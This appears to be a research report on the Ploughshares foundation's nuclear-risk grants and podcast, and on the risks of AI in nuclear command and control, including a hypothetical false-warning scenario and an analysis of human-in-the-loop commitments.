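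False alarms were another regular subject. In March 2021 the filmmaker Cynthia Lazaroff described being in Hawaii in January 2018, when the state mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. Two episodes in 2022 covered a virtual-reality documentary about that morning. The alert came from a state emergency agency, not the military's warning system, so it is better evidence of how people react to a false warning than of how a president might receive one. AI got much less attention. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast NukeTalk* lists a news segment on 3 August 2021 in which Ryan Dukeman, a doctoral student at Princeton, talked about the politics of data and AI.

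In 2023 Ploughshares changed the podcast's format, first featuring people harmed by nuclear weapons and then making a season about J. Robert Oppenheimer to coincide with the film. By 2024 it had renamed the podcast NukeTalk and was presenting nuclear weapons as a human rights issue as well as a national security one. Episodes that spring covered weapons plants and contaminated sites. In September Ploughshares returned to sole authority in an episode before the presidential election, with Knight among the guests.

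The latest season, which ran from November 2025 to 8 June 2026, was a film club in which two staff members discussed nuclear films. The films included *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and the *Mission: Impossible* series, whose last instalment has what Ploughshares' *NukeTalk* (2026) calls "an evil AI entity". Pod Engine's *NukeTalk* page listed 248 episodes since 2019. The only public sign of the podcast's audience size is its number of ratings, 97 on Apple's American store and 21 on Spotify. Ratings don't measure listeners, but these totals don't suggest a mass audience.

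NukeTalk is now part of the Story Center, an online publication that Ploughshares launched in 2024 for its grantees, staff and commissioned creators. Ploughshares' examples of the center's work include a comparison of Trump's Golden Dome missile shield with Reagan's "Star Wars" programme and a fallout video game by a young artist from New Mexico. The Story Center can respond to news within days and reach people who would not read a report on command and control. It is also less focused than the 2017 campaign, which asked the public to support one bill.

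### Grants on China

Ploughshares paid for scientific exchanges with China in its early years. Its recent grants come as China expands its arsenal of about 620 warheads. The table combines several of Ploughshares' grant lists, and some dates are estimates.

| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Fiona Cunningham's research on why China is expanding its arsenal | 2023 | Not listed |
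| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | US-China Track II dialogue and tabletop exercise on nuclear stability and risk | Probably fiscal 2024 | Not listed |
| Carnegie Endowment | Tong Zhao's research on a possible Chinese launch-under-attack posture, with a Track II meeting | Probably fiscal 2024 | Not listed |
| Foreign Policy for America | Work on diplomacy, including a US-China working group | 2023 or 2024 | Not listed |
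| Quincy Institute | Track II work towards talks among the US, China and both Koreas | Fiscal 2025 | $65,000 |
| Middlebury College | Jeffrey Lewis's analysis of North Korean and Chinese nuclear and missile activity | Fiscal 2025 | $45,000 |
| Defense Priorities Foundation | Circulating a paper on China's nuclear expansion to policymakers | On the 2026 list | Not listed |
| Geneva Graduate Institute | Preparing for Track II dialogues with Russia and China | On the 2026 list | Not listed |

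Zhao's subject is closely related to the American debate. Under a launch-under-attack posture, China would fire when its sensors indicated incoming missiles, before they landed. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, so its leaders had no reason to decide within minutes whether to launch. If they had to decide that quickly, a false alarm in Beijing could become as dangerous as one in Washington. The pledge wouldn't remove this danger, because a leader who believed a false warning would think he was retaliating.

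Cunningham's project is about why China is building up its nuclear arsenal. Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) says she was to spend a year on Chinese-language sources, interviews in East Asia and an article for a leading political science journal. China's motive affects what talks can achieve. American restraint might help if China fears that an American first strike could destroy its small arsenal, but it will probably change less if China mainly wants the status of a great nuclear power.

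The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, planned a tabletop exercise, in which participants make decisions as an imaginary crisis develops. This can reveal misunderstandings that would not emerge at a conference. For example, one side may intend a missile alert as a defensive precaution and find that the other sees it as preparation for an attack. Participants can then report to their governments, which may find the lesson easier to accept because nobody had to make an official concession.

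Unofficial, or Track II, talks are most useful when official talks have stopped. China suspended its nuclear arms-control consultations with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Track II talks had resumed in Shanghai that March after a five-year gap. Chinese participants told the Americans they were convinced that China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. Such statements are useful to hear, but scholars and retired officers cannot bind their government and may have to repeat its position. Pacific Forum, a Hawaii research institute that helped to organise the talks, later received new money from another funder, partly to support continuing US-China dialogues, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Pacific Forum International* (2024).

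The lists include the purposes of Ploughshares' own China grants but no results. They omit what participants learned from the tabletop exercise, who attended Zhao's meeting and whether any official used the advice. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but none of the grant descriptions mentions that subject. Confidentiality may explain some of the missing detail, since participants speak more freely when nobody will publish their remarks, but it also leaves donors with little basis for judging whether the money was well spent.

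The Quincy Institute had an ambitious aim for a $65,000 project, which was to promote four-party talks as a way for Washington and Beijing to prevent tension and the spread of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The institute's newer Korean grant, on Ploughshares' 2026 list, pays for an American and South Korean working group and a volume of policy recommendations. China no longer appears in the description, which suggests that the four-party idea made little progress, though Quincy may have finished that stage of its work.

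The Geneva grant may prove the best timed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2026), the leaders of the United States, Russia and China held their first formal three-way summit in late 2026, months after New START expired. If negotiations follow, officials will need ideas that experts from all three countries have already tested. Ploughshares is paying for meetings to prepare and coordinate discussions among such experts. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, describes a similar plan for a twice-yearly forum to coordinate unofficial and semi-official talks among the three powers.

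## What has it funded and said about AI in nuclear command and control?

Ploughshares has published very little about AI in nuclear command and control, and its recent grant lists don't identify any project on the subject. It gave a purpose for each of its 58 grants in fiscal 2025, and in 2026 its website described nearly 70 grants, including some of the same ones. None of these descriptions mentions AI. Ten of the fiscal 2025 grants paid for fellows' projects whose subjects the list omits, so one of those could have been about AI. The listed grant closest to the subject went to Middlebury College for videos and graphic stories about nuclear close calls.

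Older documents add little about AI. The highlights in Ploughshares Fund's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) cover six subjects, including the Iran deal and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but not AI. For 2023, Ploughshares named its grantees but described only a few of the grants. The August 2021 podcast segment on the politics of data and AI is a rare early exception.

The 2025 annual report mentions AI once, in an article on Women Transforming Global Security. Ploughshares runs this network of women leaders with Horizon 2045 and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. The network launched in New York on 21 September 2025, according to Ploughshares' *Partnerships*. Its members work on nuclear policy, climate, technology, public health and human rights, and they began with a two-day retreat on how those problems overlap. The organisers then identified areas where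 members could have an immediate effect, including "strengthening norms around AI and nuclear risk". The article doesn't specify which norms or how the network would strengthen them.

The Elders have since been more specific. Their *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) reports that two of them, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at the Vatican in July 2026. They were not acting for Ploughshares or the women's network.

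Belcher has also attended at least one event where AI was on the agenda. Her list of 2025 appearances includes a Nobel assembly in Chicago that July, which called on governments to talk more about the military implications of AI (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The list gives only the names of events, so it doesn't show whether she spoke about AI there.

Readers can easily confuse the work of Ploughshares, the American foundation, with that of Project Ploughshares, a separate Canadian organisation. This became more likely in 2024, when the foundation dropped "Fund" from its name. Project Ploughshares' *Emerging Technology & Artificial Intelligence* describes research on military technology and advocacy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without significant human involvement.

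### Where AI could enter the system

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. They identified eight uses for AI in nuclear systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They thought research and development, such as simulating how warheads age, might be among the less risky uses, while advising leaders on nuclear decisions could be extremely risky. The other uses included monitoring, war planning, communications and maintenance.

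NC3 has more than 200 components, and areas such as early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission. Six months earlier, John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as AI, and Strategic Command also analyses a lot of data outside the formal nuclear system. Shanahan expected AI to spread through those neighbouring systems in any case.

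Early warning is difficult for AI because real attacks are so rare. A program that checks 1,000 suspicious heat signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack would raise a false alarm about once a decade. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so an officer should assume that any alarm is probably false. Making the program less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns of both errors.

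AI can also combine data from satellites, radars, intercepted messages and intelligence reports. This helps when people have too much to read, but a mistake in one system can spread to the others. If two programs rely on the same bad report, their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

Decision support means software that advises commanders, for example by drafting a list of possible responses. People under stress tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, which is called automation bias. The software may also leave out an option that a person would have thought of, such as phoning the other side. Faster analysis doesn't necessarily give a leader more time to think, since commanders may act sooner instead. One panellist in Washington argued that delay is useful in a crisis because slow, human diplomacy gives both sides a chance to back down.

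Execution is at the far end, where AI would help carry out an order or, in the extreme case, launch weapons itself. People fear this use most, and governments have found it easiest to reject.

AI could cause a nuclear war even if it isn't used in nuclear command and control. Submarines and mobile launchers deter attack because an enemy can't be sure of destroying them all. If AI made them easy to find, their owner might build more weapons or, in a crisis, fire before losing them. An enemy that thought it could destroy them might also be more tempted to strike first.

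### How a false warning could reach a president

An invented example shows how these problems could combine. During a tense week with Russia, an American satellite picks up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A program that classifies heat signals labels it a possible missile launch, with 60% confidence. Another program searches for related intelligence and finds a report that Russia has moved its mobile launchers out of their bases. An AI system had taken that claim from a fake video, but the report doesn't show the source.

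A language model then writes a three-line summary for the emergency conference. The text cites satellite data and intelligence indicating a Russian launch but leaves out the 60% figure. The duty officer has perhaps two minutes to review it and approves it because it is clear and seems to fit the week's events. Ground radar ought to find no missiles, but it detects missiles later in flight than satellites do. The president, who has about seven minutes, reads the summary and chooses from a ranked list of responses, and military crews carry out the order.

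The officer who phoned William Perry about 200 Soviet missiles had already concluded that his computers were wrong. A well-written summary could hide the inconsistencies that help someone reach that conclusion. The example may be very unlikely because it requires several failures in a row, and a sceptical officer could interrupt the sequence at almost any point. But officers can't question an AI-written claim unless they know AI wrote it. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

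### The human-in-the-loop commitments

Governments mainly respond to these dangers by promising to keep a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers weapons that need a person to select and approve each target. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve its actions. The Pentagon's definition fits a drone reasonably well but is hard to apply to a warning that passes through several programs on its way to a president.

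The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the official statements, and the main American ones differ in what they cover.

| Date | Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
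| November 2024 | Statement by Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act | Carrying out the president's decision |
| May 2026 | US report for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Informing and carrying out the president's decision, "in all cases" |

In the false-warning example, the Biden-Xi statement and section 1638 would not restrict the AI-written summary, since people made the decision and carried it out. The 2022 and 2026 commitments also cover "informing" decisions, but the duty officer's approval of the summary might be enough to satisfy them. A stricter reading would require someone to check the original data, and there is no agreed definition to settle which reading is right.

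The commitments have survived a change of administration. The Pentagon is carrying out a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, so the Trump administration's clearest statement on the subject is from May 2026. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. China published a white paper in November 2025 calling for all relevant weapons to remain under human control.

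Efforts to turn these statements into rules have made little progress. An early draft of a 2023 US declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put the principle of human control into practice. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not holding talks on how to implement or enforce that principle.

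### Is the rule enough?

Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, thinks the rule is necessary, but he argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) that it can't prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) came to a similar view after its science advisers discussed how new technology could make the information behind a human decision unreliable.

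Military leaders put more weight on the benefits. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that advanced AI would give commanders a "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. He later told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Good AI analysis could also improve safety by exposing a false alarm that an overloaded crew would have missed. Despite his warnings, Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and make warheads safer.

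In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on technology and security, weighs the costs and benefits of different uses of AI. He sees opportunities in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance, but wants governments to put avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgement first. Weighing each use separately seems more helpful than arguing for or against AI in general, because the time available to catch a mistake varies. If a maintenance program fails, a crew may replace a part too early or too late, but other people have time to notice, while a bad warning of an attack gives them only minutes.

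Kimball is right that the rule isn't enough, since the people in the example could follow it and still start a war. So a government can't answer the concern just by repeating that a human will decide. Such a war isn't necessarily likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds.

Kimball's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for keeping AI in warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority and banning its use for choosing nuclear targets. Disconnection would stop a machine from launching weapons by itself, but the false warning in the example reached the weapons through people. The editorial also calls for regular reports on how each country uses AI, which might reveal weak points earlier if governments were honest, and for independent audits, which would be harder to arrange for such secret systems.

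Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to stop planning for prompt retaliation. This change would help most in the example because the president could wait for the radar. Ploughshares has supported the same change for reasons that don't depend on AI. In 2021 its research fellow Doreen Horschig urged the Biden administration to end launch on warning and sole authority, according to Ploughshares Fund. That work wouldn't appear as AI work on any grant list, but giving presidents more time to decide would make many AI errors less dangerous.

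The human-in-the-loop rule does not limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. It requires only one human, who in the American versions is presumed to be the president. A president who ordered a first strike in a rage, without consulting a computer or another person, would still comply with it. Requiring other officials to consent would address that case and might also help against a false warning, provided they didn't all read the same summary.

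### Grantees' work and who paid for it

Several Ploughshares grantees work on AI, but where the funder of that work is known, it is mostly not Ploughshares. The clearest example is the Arms Control Association's Firebreaks project, which aims to turn general worries about AI into specific safety measures. The researchers will draw up a list of policies, test them for the United States in tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other countries' arsenals whether the policies would work in those countries. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* names Carnegie Corporation as the funder.

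The grant was for $500,000 over two years from September 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced it the next month in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), as part of a round on new technology and nuclear risk. The $3.2 million round was slightly larger than everything Ploughshares awarded in fiscal 2025. Four of the seven recipients have also had recent Ploughshares grants: the association, the Federation of American Scientists, Princeton and RAND. Only the association's project is specifically about AI, and two of the others are about space.

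The Arms Control Association's brief *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* came out in November 2024, ten months before the Carnegie grant, and argued that existing efforts did too little about decision-support software. In the same fiscal year, Ploughshares gave the association $125,000 in core support, which was about 8% of its budget if that hadn't changed much since 2021. Some of that money could have paid for the brief, but nobody outside the association can tell. In August 2026 Kimball was asking supporters for special gifts towards the AI work, so Carnegie's grant evidently hasn't covered everything he wants to do.

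The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, paid for the February 2026 meeting and the federation's report on it. Carnegie gave the federation another $500,000 to work with the British American Security Information Council, also a Ploughshares grantee, on a study of how new technologies could threaten mobile launchers and submarines. Ploughshares gave the federation $90,000 in fiscal 2025 to track the world's arsenals, continue research and talk to the media. The federation thanks Matt Korda in its report. He was one of the researchers on Ploughshares' earlier launch-authority grant, so the two projects shared some expertise although they were funded separately.

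The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes journalism about AI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), by two of its editors, reports on the Vatican meeting, where John Mecklin moderated the panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems. Ploughshares supports the Bulletin's network of experts and the growth of its audience. This support could help the Bulletin's AI coverage, but only in the same indirect way as the association's core support. Ploughshares also paid towards a Kronos Quartet performance for the 2026 Doomsday Clock announcement. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a smaller grantee, published *AI in Nuclear Weapons* (Kelly, 2024), on how AI could destabilise the American arsenal.

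Fiona Cunningham's career shows the division between funders more clearly. Ploughshares funded her research on why China is expanding its arsenal. She and Michael Horowitz, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania, now lead a two-year project on US-China nuclear competition and on finding agreement between the two countries about AI. Longview and PAX sapiens are funding that project (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026). Ploughshares helped develop knowledge that the project can use, but isn't listed as a funder.

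Longview has also supported the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation with links to Silicon Valley, since at least November 2024. The institute's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024) describes work specifically on AI in NC3. In April 2025 the institute held a workshop for military, policy and technology specialists, and Longview then gave the institute more money to look for common ground on the risks and benefits.

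In December 2025, Carnegie added a grant for the institute to train 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year in AI, including at boot camps in Silicon Valley. It did so because most nuclear experts outside government don't know enough about AI to judge its effects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*. Ploughshares has its own training programme, the Nuclear Futures Fellowship, but none of the fellowship projects described on its 2026 list is about AI.

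AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* names ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the American defence and energy departments, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The article is sceptical about the danger. It doesn't name Ploughshares, but its list is incomplete and also leaves out Longview.
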